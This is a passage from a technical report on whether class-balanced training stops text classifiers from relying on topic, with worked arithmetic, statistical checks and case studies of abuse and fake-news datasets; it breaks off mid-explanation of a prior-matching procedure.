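# Does class-balanced training data stop text classifiers from relying on topic?

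## What class balancing changes and what it leaves unchanged

Text classification assigns each document to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes, as when a spam filter separates spam from other mail. Developers usually build a classifier from training data, a collection of documents that people have labeled. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's predictions match those labels as often as possible. For two classes, *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) defines a document as a sequence of words, its label as −1 or 1, and the classifier as a function that maps the document's features to one of those two values. This definition doesn't limit which features the function may use.

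A document's topic is what it is about, such as politics or sport. Researchers take it from metadata (such as an article's newspaper section), a human annotator, or a topic model. A topic model is a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes documents by those groups. Real documents often mix topics, so *Topics to Avoid* (2019) represents each document as a list of topic proportions that add up to one. The worked example in this section gives each document a single topic to keep the arithmetic short.

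Many classifiers have to detect something other than topic, such as genre, abuse or false news, but topic and class often coincide in their training data because of how the texts happened to be collected. Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, give the example of a model for recognising pages of frequently asked questions (FAQs), which can learn to look for "hurricane" and "tax advice" if the FAQs in its training corpus happen to deal with those subjects. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this kind of rule a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as those of real use. A topic shortcut is a learned rule that predicts the label from topic when the relation between the two will not hold in use.

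A topic is wider than any single word, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) illustrate with restaurant reviews in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*. Most of the training texts about food are positive, and the model then labels a complaint about a "Thai steak" as positive, although those words never occurred in training. Much of the literature provides only indirect evidence about reliance on topic because it concerns narrower cues, such as the word "spielberg", to which a film-review classifier in *Identifying Spurious Correlations* gave a large positive weight.

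### Why people balance classes

Class balancing addresses a different problem, which is that some classes are much rarer than others in real collections. Henning, Beluch and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance* that hateful tweets are much rarer than harmless ones, even though the purpose of a hate-speech detector is to find them. An algorithm that minimises its total number of errors can neglect the rare class and still score well. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a review of resampling methods for tabular data, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) repeat an example from mammography in which a decision tree classified about 97% of cases correctly, while always predicting the majority class would have been correct 97.68% of the time.

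One response is to change the measure. Balanced accuracy, for instance, averages the share of correct answers within each class, so the rule that always gives the majority answer drops to 50% on a two-class problem. The other response is to change the training, and LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, describe the three usual ways of doing so:

- Downsampling removes documents at random from the larger class until it is as small as the smaller one.
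- Oversampling keeps every document but draws the rare class more often. At each draw the procedure picks a class with equal probability, then picks a document at random from that class.
- Loss weighting multiplies the penalty for an error on the rare class by the ratio of the class sizes, so that nine times fewer documents count nine times as much each.

Class balancing, in any of these forms, makes the classes equally large or equally weighted in the training data without regard to topic. It is unclear how much this helps even with class imbalance, the problem it is meant to address. Intharah and colleagues report that in independent studies the gains shrink once researchers use a strong learning algorithm and tune the decision threshold, the probability above which an example is classified as positive. Their evidence comes from tabular data, however, and Henning and colleagues count resampling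 among the simple measures that can improve performance on text.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use Bayes' rule to separate class imbalance from shortcuts. They write the probability of a label given an input as a product of three factors: one for the core features that bear on the label, one for attributes that may merely accompany it, such as topic, and one for the overall frequency of the class. Class imbalance is a skew in the class-frequency factor, and a spurious correlation is a skew in the attribute factor. A corpus can have either skew without the other.

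### A corpus of politics and sport

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 positive documents (800 about politics and 200 about sport) and 9,000 negative ones (1,800 about politics and 7,200 about sport). Each of the four combinations of topic and class is a cell, which much of the literature calls a group. Downsampling picks 1,000 of the negatives at random. One negative in five is about politics, so the sample will contain about 200 documents on politics, give or take a dozen or so, and about 800 on sport.

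| | Original corpus | Classes equalised at random | All four cells equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, politics | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| Positive, sport | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Negative, politics | 1,800 | about 200 | 200 |
| Negative, sport | 7,200 | about 800 | 200 |
| Politics among positives | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Politics among negatives | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Positives among politics documents | 31% | 80% | 50% |
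| Positives among sport documents | 3% | 20% | 50% |
| Odds ratio | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Best accuracy from topic alone | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy of always answering "negative" | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0 |

Downsampling does not change the mix of topics within each class, P(topic | class), or the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a positive label in the two topics. In the original corpus, those odds are 800 to 1,800 (4 to 9) for politics and 200 to 7,200 (1 to 36) for sport, a ratio of 16. After downsampling, the odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, and their ratio is still 16.

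Balancing does change the probability of a positive label given the topic. For politics, it rises from 31% (800 of 2,600) to 80% (800 of 1,000). This changes the best strategy for a topic-only baseline, a classifier that uses only a document's topic. In the original corpus, negatives are the majority in both topics, so the baseline does best by predicting "negative" every time, which is 90% accurate. In the balanced corpus, it can predict "positive" for politics and "negative" for sport and be right 80% of the time, against 50% for a constant prediction. This topic rule is also 80% accurate on the original corpus (800 plus 7,200 out of 10,000), so it beats constant prediction after balancing only because the accuracy of constant prediction fell from 90% to 50%.

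Mutual information puts the same change on a scale that does not depend on any one rule. It measures how much knowing the topic reduces uncertainty about the label, on average. Uncertainty here means entropy, H: for a label that is positive with probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit for an even split between two labels and 0 when the label is certain. The mutual information between topic and label is the entropy of the label minus its average entropy within each topic, and it is zero exactly when topic and label are independent. In the original corpus, the label's entropy is 0.469 bits overall, 0.890 within politics and 0.179 within sport. Politics makes up 26% of the corpus and sport 74%, so the weighted average within topics is 0.364 bits and the mutual information is 0.105 bits. In the balanced corpus, the label's entropy is 1 bit overall and 0.722 within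 either topic, so the mutual information is 0.278 bits.

Part of that rise occurs because balancing the classes makes the label harder to guess before the topic is known. The share of the label's entropy that topic explains rises only from 22% to 28%. The odds ratio, which is a better measure of the association between topic and label, does not change.

Topic could also do harm before balancing, even though no topic-only rule could beat the constant answer, because classifiers combine topic with other evidence. Suppose one document is about politics and another about sport, and that, within each topic, the rest of the document's wording is three times as likely in a positive document as in a negative one. In the original corpus, the odds that the politics document is positive are 4/9 × 3, a probability of 57%, and the odds for the sport document are 1/36 × 3, or 8%. After class balancing,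 the probabilities are 92% and 43%. Both before and after balancing, a classifier using these probabilities would label the politics document positive and the sport document negative, although the evidence apart from topic is equally strong.

Two more terms come out of the example. Aligned documents carry the usual label for their topic in the training data, and conflicting documents carry the other one. In the class-balanced corpus the conflicting documents are the 200 negatives about politics and the 200 positives about sport. The topic-only rule gets every one of them wrong, so its overall 80% conceals two cells with an accuracy of zero. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the cell where a classifier does worst, exposes this at once. (Before balancing, the usual label for politics was "negative". Downsampling reversed it.)

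### Why random balancing leaves topics in place

The constancy of P(topic | class) does not depend on the numbers chosen. Let r be the probability that the sampling procedure keeps a document of a given class. Random downsampling takes no account of topic, so r is the same for every topic within the class. By Bayes' rule,

P(topic | class, kept) = P(topic | class) × P(kept | topic, class) / P(kept | class) = P(topic | class) × r / r = P(topic | class).

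Oversampling has the same result, because the procedure LaBonte and colleagues describe draws each document from its own class's existing distribution. Loss weighting gives every document in a class the same weight, which cancels just as r does. The argument also applies to properties other than topic, so random class balancing preserves, in expectation, the distribution of words, authors and publishers within each class.

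For any topic, the odds of a positive label are the product of two fractions, P(topic | positive) / P(topic | negative) and P(positive) / P(negative). Balancing changes only the second, here from 1/9 to 1, so every topic's odds grow by a factor of nine and the ratio between any two topics' odds stays the same. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, use the corresponding relation for a model's predicted probabilities. If sampling keeps all positives and a fraction π₀ of negatives, the logarithm of every prediction's odds shifts by one constant, log π₀, so the shift can be reversed. With π₀ = 1/9, their formula turns the 80% for politics back into 31%. The factor of 16 between the odds for politics and sport does not change under this correction.

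The proof covers only methods that treat all documents of a class alike, which several popular remedies do not do. SMOTE, reviewed by Intharah and colleagues, creates artificial minority examples at points between existing ones. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the correction for a changed class share, which works after undersampling, does not work after SMOTE, because SMOTE also distorts the distribution within the class. Liu used five tabular data sets and did not measure topic. Henning and colleagues' survey contains further exceptions. Focal loss gives less weight to documents on which the model is already confident, and those may well be the aligned ones. Searching for extra positives by keyword can produce a biased set, and the keywords would plausibly skew its topics. When documents carry several labels, balanced sampling favours some members of a class over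 others.

Training sets with equal distributions can still contain different numbers of distinct documents. Downsampling leaves about 200 of the 1,800 negative documents about politics. Oversampling keeps all 1,800, but each of the 200 positive sport documents appears about nine times as often as a negative one. LaBonte and colleagues found that classifiers trained in these ways can behave quite differently.

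A corpus can have nearly equal classes and still have topic labels that predict the class perfectly. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a widely used collection of 21,417 genuine and 23,481 fake news articles. No subject label in its metadata occurs in both classes, so a classifier given only that label, and none of the text, reached a perfect F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall). However, the genuine articles carry labels such as "politicsNews" and the fake ones labels such as "politics", so the score reflects differences in naming as well as any difference in topic.

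### Balancing topic and class together

Joint balancing makes every cell equally large, or gives every cell equal total weight. In the example, the smallest cell has 200 documents, so joint downsampling keeps 200 from each cell, or 800 of the original 10,000. Half the documents in both politics and sport are then positive. The odds ratio between topic and label is 1, their mutual information is zero, and a topic-only rule scores 50%, the same as always giving one answer.

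*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) discusses a similar condition for single words, under which a data set is "competent" if every label is equally likely given any one word. Joint balancing applies this condition to topics instead of words, which is a much weaker requirement. It removes the association between labels and the listed topics, but doesn't control for finer subjects within them. Politics documents could be split evenly between two labels, for example, while most of those about elections have one label and most of those about taxation have the other.

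The arithmetic above covers only what a classifier could gain from topic. It leaves open whether topic predicts the label in a given training set, if so, whether the trained model uses it, and whether a given kind of balancing stops the model from relying on it. Accuracy in each cell can help answer the second question, as can a topic-disjoint test, which uses documents on topics absent from training. On the third, equal class sizes alone don't guarantee that a model won't rely on topic. Roussinov and Sharoff trained on equally many documents of each genre, and performance still fell when the topics changed.

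## Checking whether topic predicts the label in the training data

Before training a text classifier, a developer can check whether topic predicts the label in the training set. This involves assigning each document a topic, counting how often each topic appears in each class, and measuring how well a predictor given only the topic labels new documents. The counting is easy, but it is harder to get usable topics and to judge whether a link between topic and label matters.

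### Assigning topics

The easiest source of topic labels is metadata, such as a newspaper section, a forum's name, or the search query that retrieved the document. These labels may reflect where a text came from more than what it is about, as in the fake-news corpus Verma audited, where the subject labels revealed the class. Such labels need mapping onto one scheme that covers both classes before a table of them is informative.

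A topic model infers topics from the text itself. In the best-known one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), each topic is a probability distribution over words, and the user sets the number of topics in advance. These may not be topics in the ordinary sense. Ousidhoum, Song and Yeung (2020), in *Comparative Evaluation of Label-Agnostic Selection Bias in Multilingual Hate Speech Datasets*, ran LDA on eleven hate-speech collections, and one of the English "topics" consisted of a swear word, "like" and "know". Such a topic will predict abuse well, but only because swearing is part of what the annotators were labeling. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, describe a topic model that picked out vocabulary common in African-American English, and posts using that vocabulary were more likely to be labeled toxic. Someone therefore has to read each topic's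 top words and some of its documents, and set aside topics that describe tone or dialect.

Language models can also assign topics, but the results vary. *CzechTopic* (2026) found that the strongest models detected topics in historical Czech documents nearly as well as human annotators, while weaker ones did much worse. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (2025) compared LDA with tools in which a language model generates the topics. One of these tools, TopicGPT, matched LDA on a collection of bills but produced overly general topics on science fiction. Small models run locally grouped documents worst. In the best method overall, people corrected LDA's topics, which took about 50 labeled documents.

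Errors in the topic labels can make the link between topic and class look weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose that, in the class-balanced corpus of politics and sport from the previous section, the labeling tool gets the topic of one document in five wrong, regardless of class. The share of politics among positives falls from 80% to 68%, the share among negatives rises from 20% to 32%, and the odds ratio drops from 16 to about 4.5. A weak link may therefore only mean that the topic labels are inaccurate. Errors that depend on the class, as with the swearing topic, exaggerate the link. Checking a separate sample from each class by hand catches both kinds of error.

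### From a table to a topic-only baseline

The table has a row for each topic and a column for each class. Dividing each count by its row total gives P(class | topic), which can be compared with that class's share of the whole training set.

Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, built such tables for slurs and profanity, which are keywords and not topics, but the same analysis applies to topics. In one collection of social-media posts, 99% contained such a keyword; in another, 32% did. They measured the link between keyword and label with the chi-squared statistic, which grows as the counts move further from those expected if the two were independent. It was 619 for the first collection and 57,343 for the second, partly because the second is four times as large. Dividing by the number of posts and taking the square root removes the effect of size and gives Cramér's V, which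 runs from 0 (independence) to 1. It is 0.16 for the first collection and 0.76 for the second.

Yet the percentages in the two tables look similar. In both collections, about one in six posts with a keyword was normal, compared with 78% and 92% of the posts without one. Almost every post in the first collection has a keyword, so having one hardly distinguishes posts from each other. Similarly, a topic that covers nearly the whole corpus can't help much in predicting the label.

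A topic-only baseline summarizes the table in a single score. The simplest version predicts the most common class among each topic's training documents. If documents mix topics, the baseline can be a logistic regression on the topic proportions. The score has to come from held-out documents, because small topics can look predictive by chance. If labels were assigned by coin flip and every topic had five documents, each topic's most common label would match 69% of the training documents on average, but only 50% of new ones.

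Plain accuracy can hide the link between topic and label when the classes are unequal in size, as it did in the original corpus of politics and sport. Weighting the classes equally when training the baseline, then scoring it by balanced accuracy, reveals the link. Verma recommends baselines that use only metadata as a routine check that needs few resources.

The check then needs repeating with coarser and finer topics. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, drew samples from 1.8 million posts on the Civil Comments platform. Abusive posts made up 8.1% of the random sample, 9.3% of the posts containing words from a broad list of contentious subjects, and 13.6% of the posts mentioning "Trump". A check that used only the broad list would have found very little difference from the random sample.

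Finer topics have fewer documents each and are less clearly separated. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) discusses a fan-fiction collection in which supposedly different topics shared named entities and keywords. A topic-only baseline that stays at chance at several levels of detail is much stronger evidence that topic doesn't predict the label than one that stays at chance at a single level.

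### Telling a real link from chance

The baseline gives one score for the whole corpus and doesn't identify the topics responsible. For that, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a test that takes one feature at a time. They applied it to words, but the arithmetic is the same for topics. Let n be the number of documents on a topic, p̂ the share of them that carry a given label, and p₀ the share expected by chance. Then

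z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, so z is the number of standard errors between the observed and expected shares. With two equally common labels, p₀ is 0.5. If 800 of 1,000 documents on a topic carry one label, the deviation is 0.3, the standard error is 0.0158, and z is about 19. If 5,200 of 10,000 do, the deviation is only 0.02, but the larger sample lowers the standard error to 0.005, so z is 4.

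| Documents on the topic | With the label | Share | z | Uncertainty about the label removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 1.9 | 0.278 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 19 | 0.278 |
| 10,000 | 5,200 | 52% | 4 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 520,000 | 52% | 40 | 0.001 |

When the classes are unequal, p₀ should be the overall share of the class. In the original corpus, 800 of the 2,600 politics documents (31%) are positive, against an expected 10%, so z is about 35. The count should include only original documents, because the copies that oversampling adds raise n without adding information. Many posts by one author have a similar effect, because they aren't independent.

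The threshold for z rises with the number of features the developer tests. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, a corpus of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They divided a significance level of 0.01 by the number of words, which gives a threshold of about 5. The same rule gives about 3.5 for 50 topics. A z of 4 would therefore be significant for one of 50 topics but not for one of 28,000 words.

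Large corpora make small links between topic and label detectable because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of documents. To reach a z of 4, a topic with 100 documents needs 70% of them to carry one label. With 10,000 documents, 52% is enough, and with a million, 50.2%. Gardner and colleagues also explain why such small deviations are common. They imagine a collector who draws from a perfectly even source but discards, with probability r, any example that has a certain feature and the "wrong" label. The share of the other label among examples with that feature then becomes 1/(2 − r). Discarding about one in thirteen of the "wrong" examples produces a share of 52%, and discarding three in four produces 80%. Collecting more data the same way doesn't change the share, but it makes the deviation easier to detect. When Gardner and colleagues took a random 24% of SNLI,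 far fewer words crossed the threshold.

A high z does not make a small link useful to a model. The last row of the table has twice the z of the second, yet the topic there removes almost no uncertainty about the label. Weak links may still have some influence when the feature is common. For each class, Gardner and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and gave trained models each word alone as input. A model trained on SNLI assigned the class a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher, on average, for the high-z words than for the low-z words. The high-z words included very common ones such as "for" and "to". On a much smaller data set the difference was 2 points. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, and the experiment did not test topics directly. For a topic, z is best used only to decide whether a link is real, while the odds ratio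 or the baseline's score shows whether it is large.

### How topic bias got into abuse data

In a well-documented case from research on abusive language, the link between topic and label came from the way people searched for examples. At most about 3% of tweets are abusive, so people who build data sets search where abuse is common. Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy built a widely used data set in 2016 by searching Twitter for words likely to accompany abuse. As a result, 35% of its 16,165 tweets are abusive, but many of the tweets discuss women's role in sport, especially whether women are fit to be football commentators.

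Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, ranked the words in this data set by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of P(abusive | word) / P(abusive). The top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In a Twitter collection that came closer to a random sample, slurs and swear words took the top places. (Gardner and colleagues point out a weakness of this measure, which is that a word seen only once can reach the top of the ranking. The z-statistic allows for the number of occurrences.)

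Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy data and ran it on 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It labeled 70% of them abusive, but manual inspection found that at most 5% were. They also deleted 25 topical words, 0.2% of the vocabulary, before training and testing on the original data, and the F1 score fell from 80.5 to 74.7. The lower score probably still overstates how well the classifier does without topical words, since they chose the 25 from an arbitrary top 100 and other topical words remained. Both experiments concern hand-picked words, but they picked the words because they indicate a topic, so the results are closer to direct evidence about topic than most work on single words.

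The search terms were also linked to the label, "WomenAgainstFeminism" to abusive tweets and "gamergate" to harmless ones. Deleting all 17 search terms lowered F1 to 76.3. Searching with several terms links topic to class whenever the terms return different proportions of abuse, so it is worth recording which query retrieved each document and treating the query as another topic variable.

Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the data, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. The apparent link between football and abuse may therefore partly reflect what a few people liked to post about. Testing the topic-only baseline on tweets by authors who are not in its training data shows whether topic predicts the label for other people.

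Garg and colleagues' survey also covers B₁ and B₂, two metrics that Ousidhoum and colleagues devised to measure this kind of selection bias. Both compare the words in each LDA topic with a list of keywords like those data collectors search for, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning). B₁ averages the similarity over all pairs of topic word and keyword, then over topics. B₂ averages the highest similarity in each topic, so it shows how regularly topics contain a word similar to a keyword.

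Neither metric uses the labels, because Ousidhoum and colleagues wanted to check the collection before annotation. A high score means that the corpus stays close to the subjects of the search, but not that those subjects predict the class, since abusive and harmless posts could cover them equally. The scores can also depend on the number of topics chosen. For the French collection, B₁ was 0.34 with two topics, 0.21 with seven and 0.37 with a hundred.

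The scores may be of limited use even for studying the search. When Ousidhoum and colleagues replaced their general keyword list with the terms actually used to collect the Waseem and Hovy data, the scores hardly changed. They took this to mean that hate-speech collections resemble one another, but it could equally mean that the metrics are insensitive to the choice of keywords. The table of topic by class is more informative about whether topic predicts the label.

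### Deciding whether topic is legitimate evidence

A strong link between topic and label is a problem only if it won't hold where the classifier is used. If posts about some subject are abusive more often on the site where the classifier will run, the subject is evidence of abuse, and a classifier that ignores it loses some accuracy. Verma's corresponding condition for publisher style is that the mutual information between style and label is much greater in the benchmark than in deployment, and the same comparison works for topic.

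In practice, this means labeling a random sample of documents on each suspect topic from the setting where the classifier will be used, then comparing the results with the training table. The 500 tweets about football and sport provide such a comparison, and the relation between topic and label clearly did not hold in them. It is fairer to compare the odds ratio between topics, because a different overall share of abuse doesn't by itself change it.

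Razo and Kübler's samples show that the relation between topic and abuse can differ between sites. Sampling Civil Comments with a broad list of contentious subjects raised the share of abusive posts slightly, from 8.1% to 9.3%, but the same approach on Wikipedia's discussion pages lowered it from 9.5% to 6.2%. A classifier that had learned from Civil Comments to treat those subjects as a mild sign of abuse would have been wrong on Wikipedia. When no sample exists from the place where the classifier will be used, the next best guide is how the corpus was collected. A link between topic and label that came from search terms or the choice of publishers deserves little trust.

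A topic can also predict the label after deployment and still be something a classifier shouldn't rely on, and counting how often the two occur together can't identify these cases. Garg and colleagues reproduce a scheme that sorts the terms over-represented in toxic data into desirable cues, such as insults, and undesirable ones, which are neutral in themselves. They give "Muslims" and "Islam" as examples of words that models come to associate with toxicity because they occur so often in Islamophobic comments. A detector that flags posts for mentioning Islam would silence some of the people it is meant to protect, even if posts that mention Islam are more often toxic on that site.

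Gardner and colleagues go much further, arguing that in tasks requiring language understanding, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. They call such a task a competency problem. It meets the condition given earlier for a "competent" data set, with any simple feature in place of a word: when there are two labels, p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. They argue this because meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

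They grant that a system built to sort real reviews benefits from the correlation, but they object that this benefit does not show whether the system understands how people express sentiment. For that purpose, they call the correlation a red herring. So the disagreement with the deployment test is largely about what the classifier is for. Someone who wants to filter posts on a particular site has good reason to prefer the deployment test. Critics of the stronger standard have replied that full balancing would destroy useful information.

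The claim has exceptions, and its scope is unclear. In their study of whether a prepositional phrase belongs to a verb or a noun, Gardner and colleagues exempt some strong correlations, such as the one for "have" followed by "of", because the grammar nearly fixes the answer. They also concede that the definition of a "simple" feature is somewhat arbitrary. They mostly mean words, and they leave open whether the claim covers topic, which a reader infers from many words together.

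The table and the baseline describe only the training data, so they can't show how much a classifier relies on topic. A classifier may make little use of a strong link between topic and label if other wording predicts the label better, and it may pick up a link that the chosen topics were too coarse to reveal. The word ranking for the Waseem and Hovy data was a reason to suspect that the classifier relied on topic, but the ranking would have been the same if the classifier had flagged only 5% of the new football tweets. Wiegand and colleagues had to run the classifier on those tweets to find that it flagged 70% of them.

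## Testing whether a trained classifier relies on topic

A classifier relies on topic if changing a document's topic, while keeping everything that bears on the label the same, would change the classifier's output. Nobody can make that change cleanly to a real document, because turning an election report into a sports report alters nearly every word. The available tests are therefore indirect. Some compare accuracy on documents where topic and label are related in different ways. Others remove topical information or look for it inside the model.

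### Accuracy in each cell

The easiest test to run needs only held-out documents with topic labels. Suppose a classifier is trained on the class-balanced corpus of politics and sport, in which most positives are about politics and most negatives are about sport, and has the following accuracy for each combination of class and topic.

| | Politics | Sport |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 97% (aligned) | 70% (conflicting) |
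| Negative | 60% (conflicting) | 93% (aligned) |

Average accuracy is 95% on aligned documents and 65% on conflicting ones. A held-out sample from the same corpus contains four aligned documents for every conflicting one, so overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 65% = 89%. The same classifier would get 80% on a test set with equal numbers of each, and 71% if the four-to-one ratio were reversed. The 89% is a fair estimate of accuracy only where topic and label go together as they did in training.

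*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar split for question-answering models. It divides validation examples into those a model can answer using a known shortcut and those it can't, then computes the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. Here that drop would be (95 − 65) / 95, or 32%.

The four cells are more informative than the two averages. The classifier labels 97% of positive politics documents as positive, against 70% of positive sport documents, a gap of 27 points. Among negatives the gap is 33 points in the same direction (40% against 7%). This is the pattern a topic shortcut would produce, because politics documents are labelled positive more often in both classes. If sport documents were harder to classify, accuracy would be lower for sport in both classes. A general bias towards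 "positive" would make accuracy higher for positives in both topics.

Mislabeled documents can produce a smaller gap of the same kind. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 politics documents are really positive and 200 are negative, and that annotators mislabeled a random 2% of them. Sixteen positive documents would then be labeled negative, and four negative documents would be labeled positive. About 7.5% of the negative labels would be wrong, compared with 0.5% of the positive labels. A perfect classifier would therefore appear to score 99.5% on aligned documents and 92.5% on conflicting ones. It is worth rereading a sample of the conflicting documents before attributing the gap to the model.

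Conflicting documents are also scarce by definition. With 40 of them, a measured accuracy of 65% has a standard error of 7.5 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be 50% or 80%. Even a large, well-measured gap may be due to something that accompanies topic, such as the publisher or the author.

### Reversing the relation between topic and label

A more demanding test is to train a model only on aligned documents and test it on conflicting ones. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, did this for misinformation detectors on 16 data sets. They used an automatic classifier to assign each text one of eight topics, then merged the topics into two groups: sport, arts, business and health in the first, and lifestyle, science, politics and crime in the second. The training and validation sets contained only genuine texts from the first group and false texts from the second.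 The test set contained the opposite combinations, so a detector that relied only on topic group would get every text wrong. As a control, they trained the same detector on a random sample of the same size.

The table gives the average accuracy over the 16 data sets, calculated from their results with each data set counted equally.

| Detector | Control | Topic relation reversed | Data sets where accuracy fell / stayed equal / rose |
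|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1% | 56.2% | 13 / 1 / 2 |
| DeBERTa | 82.0% | 72.9% | 12 / 2 / 2 |
| CMTR | 81.0% | 51.8% | 13 / 1 / 2 |
| DISC | 83.9% | 58.2% | 14 / 0 / 2 |

Wan and colleagues trained a small classifier on the output of two pretrained language models, BERT and DeBERTa, which they left unchanged. They also tested two debiasing methods. CMTR summarizes texts before classifying them, and DISC tries to separate causal features from spurious ones. Both methods lost more accuracy than DeBERTa, whose largest drop was from 80.7% to 35.1% on the Tianchi data set.

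The individual results are very noisy. The topic test sets contain between 11 and 77 texts, and the researchers reported the best of five runs. On the smallest set, DeBERTa's fall from 81.8% to 63.6% means it misclassified two more texts. On a set of 45 texts, BERT scored 22.2% in the control condition, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The fall in the averages across four detectors is better evidence than any single figure.

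The experiment shows that these detectors can learn a topic shortcut when the training data contain a perfect one. It does not show whether detectors trained on the original data rely on topic, and in most of those data sets genuine and false texts had similar topics. Wan and colleagues had also sampled the data sets to make the classes more equal, but splitting them by topic afterwards may have made the classes less equal again. No detector's average score fell to zero, so they had all learned something besides the topic rule.

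*The Topic Confusion Task* (2021) swaps topics between training and test to find the source of errors in authorship attribution, where the label is the author. It needs at least four authors who have each written about the same topics. In training, one group of authors appears only with topic 1 and the other only with topic 2. In the test, the topics are swapped. If the model attributes a text to someone in the wrong group, this suggests that topic caused the error, because that person wrote about the same topic in training. If it picks the wrong author within the right group, topic can't explain the error, because neither author wrote about that topic in training. Instead, the model's features failed to distinguish the two authors' styles. Measuring accuracy alone would combine the two kinds of error.

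A test can also vary the strength of the relation between topic and label by degrees, instead of fully reversing it. *Style or Content?* (2026) trains style classifiers with different amounts of content overlap between the styles, then tests each one at other levels of overlap. Classifiers trained with little overlap, where content predicted the style, did well on matching test data but much worse when content was no longer predictive. Those trained with high overlap held up better. Content here is close to what this report calls topic, and the result shows why a held-out sample from the same corpus can't reveal that a classifier relies on it.

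### Testing on unseen topics

Reversed tests need documents whose topic suggests the wrong label, and some corpora have very few. A topic-disjoint test doesn't need them, because it holds out whole topics instead. It measures how well the classifier works on new topics, which is often what a developer wants to know, but it tests reliance on topic less directly. For example, a rule that associates football with abuse would mislabel harmless football tweets, but it doesn't apply to tweets about gardening, where the classifier may use better evidence. A classifier can therefore do well on a topic-disjoint test and still rely on topic for the subjects in its training data.

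A classifier can also fail on new topics because they tend to come with new vocabulary, new sources and different class proportions. The amount and variety of training data also affect the result. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey, describes a 2014 experiment in which training on one topic and testing on another reduced accuracy, but training on several other topics together made up the loss. On chat texts, one method reached 57% after training on several other topics, compared with 39% when it was trained and tested on the same topic. Roussinov and Sharoff's comparison of on-topic and off-topic genre classification avoids part of this problem by controlling the training topics.

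### The audit of a fake-news corpus

Verma's 2026 audit of the fake-news corpus ISOT, a single-author preprint with published code, shows how the result of a topic-disjoint test depends on the measure used. ISOT's classes are nearly equal in size, but its subject labels alone are enough to identify the class.

Verma first removed the obvious giveaways: the subject and date fields, the name of the news agency Reuters (present in 99% of genuine articles and almost no fake ones), and exact duplicates. With the duplicates left in, 19% of test articles would also have appeared in the training set. Removing the agency name and the duplicates lowered a simple classifier's F1 on a random test split only from 0.9935 to 0.9814.

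For the topic-disjoint test, Verma trained two classifiers on genuine articles labeled "politicsNews" and fake ones labeled "News", "politics" or "left-news", then tested them on genuine articles labeled "worldnews" and fake ones labeled "Government News", "US_News" or "Middle-east". The classifiers were a linear one, which adds up weights for words and word pairs, and DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model. The last row of the table is derived from the other results.

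| | Linear, random split | Linear, unseen topics | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, unseen topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9993 | 0.2592 |
| F1, class proportions matched | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9993 | 0.6886 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 1.0000 | 0.8711 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 1.0000 | 0.9654 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9910 | 0.9475 | 0.9993 | 0.6131 |
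| Genuine articles labeled fake | 0.6% | 5.5% | under 0.1% | 77% |

The fall in F1 for the linear model, from 0.9905 to 0.8067, is hard to interpret because the class proportions changed along with the topics. Fake articles make up 46.1% of the random test set but only 11.9% of the topic-disjoint one. F1 combines recall (the share of fake articles that the classifier finds) with precision (the share of its "fake" verdicts that are right), and precision depends on how common fake articles are. If π is their share, r the recall and f the share of genuine articles labeled fake, then

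precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

With r = 0.95 and f = 0.055, precision is 0.94 when 46.1% of articles are fake and 0.70 when 11.9% are. To allow for this, Verma used a procedure called prior matching:

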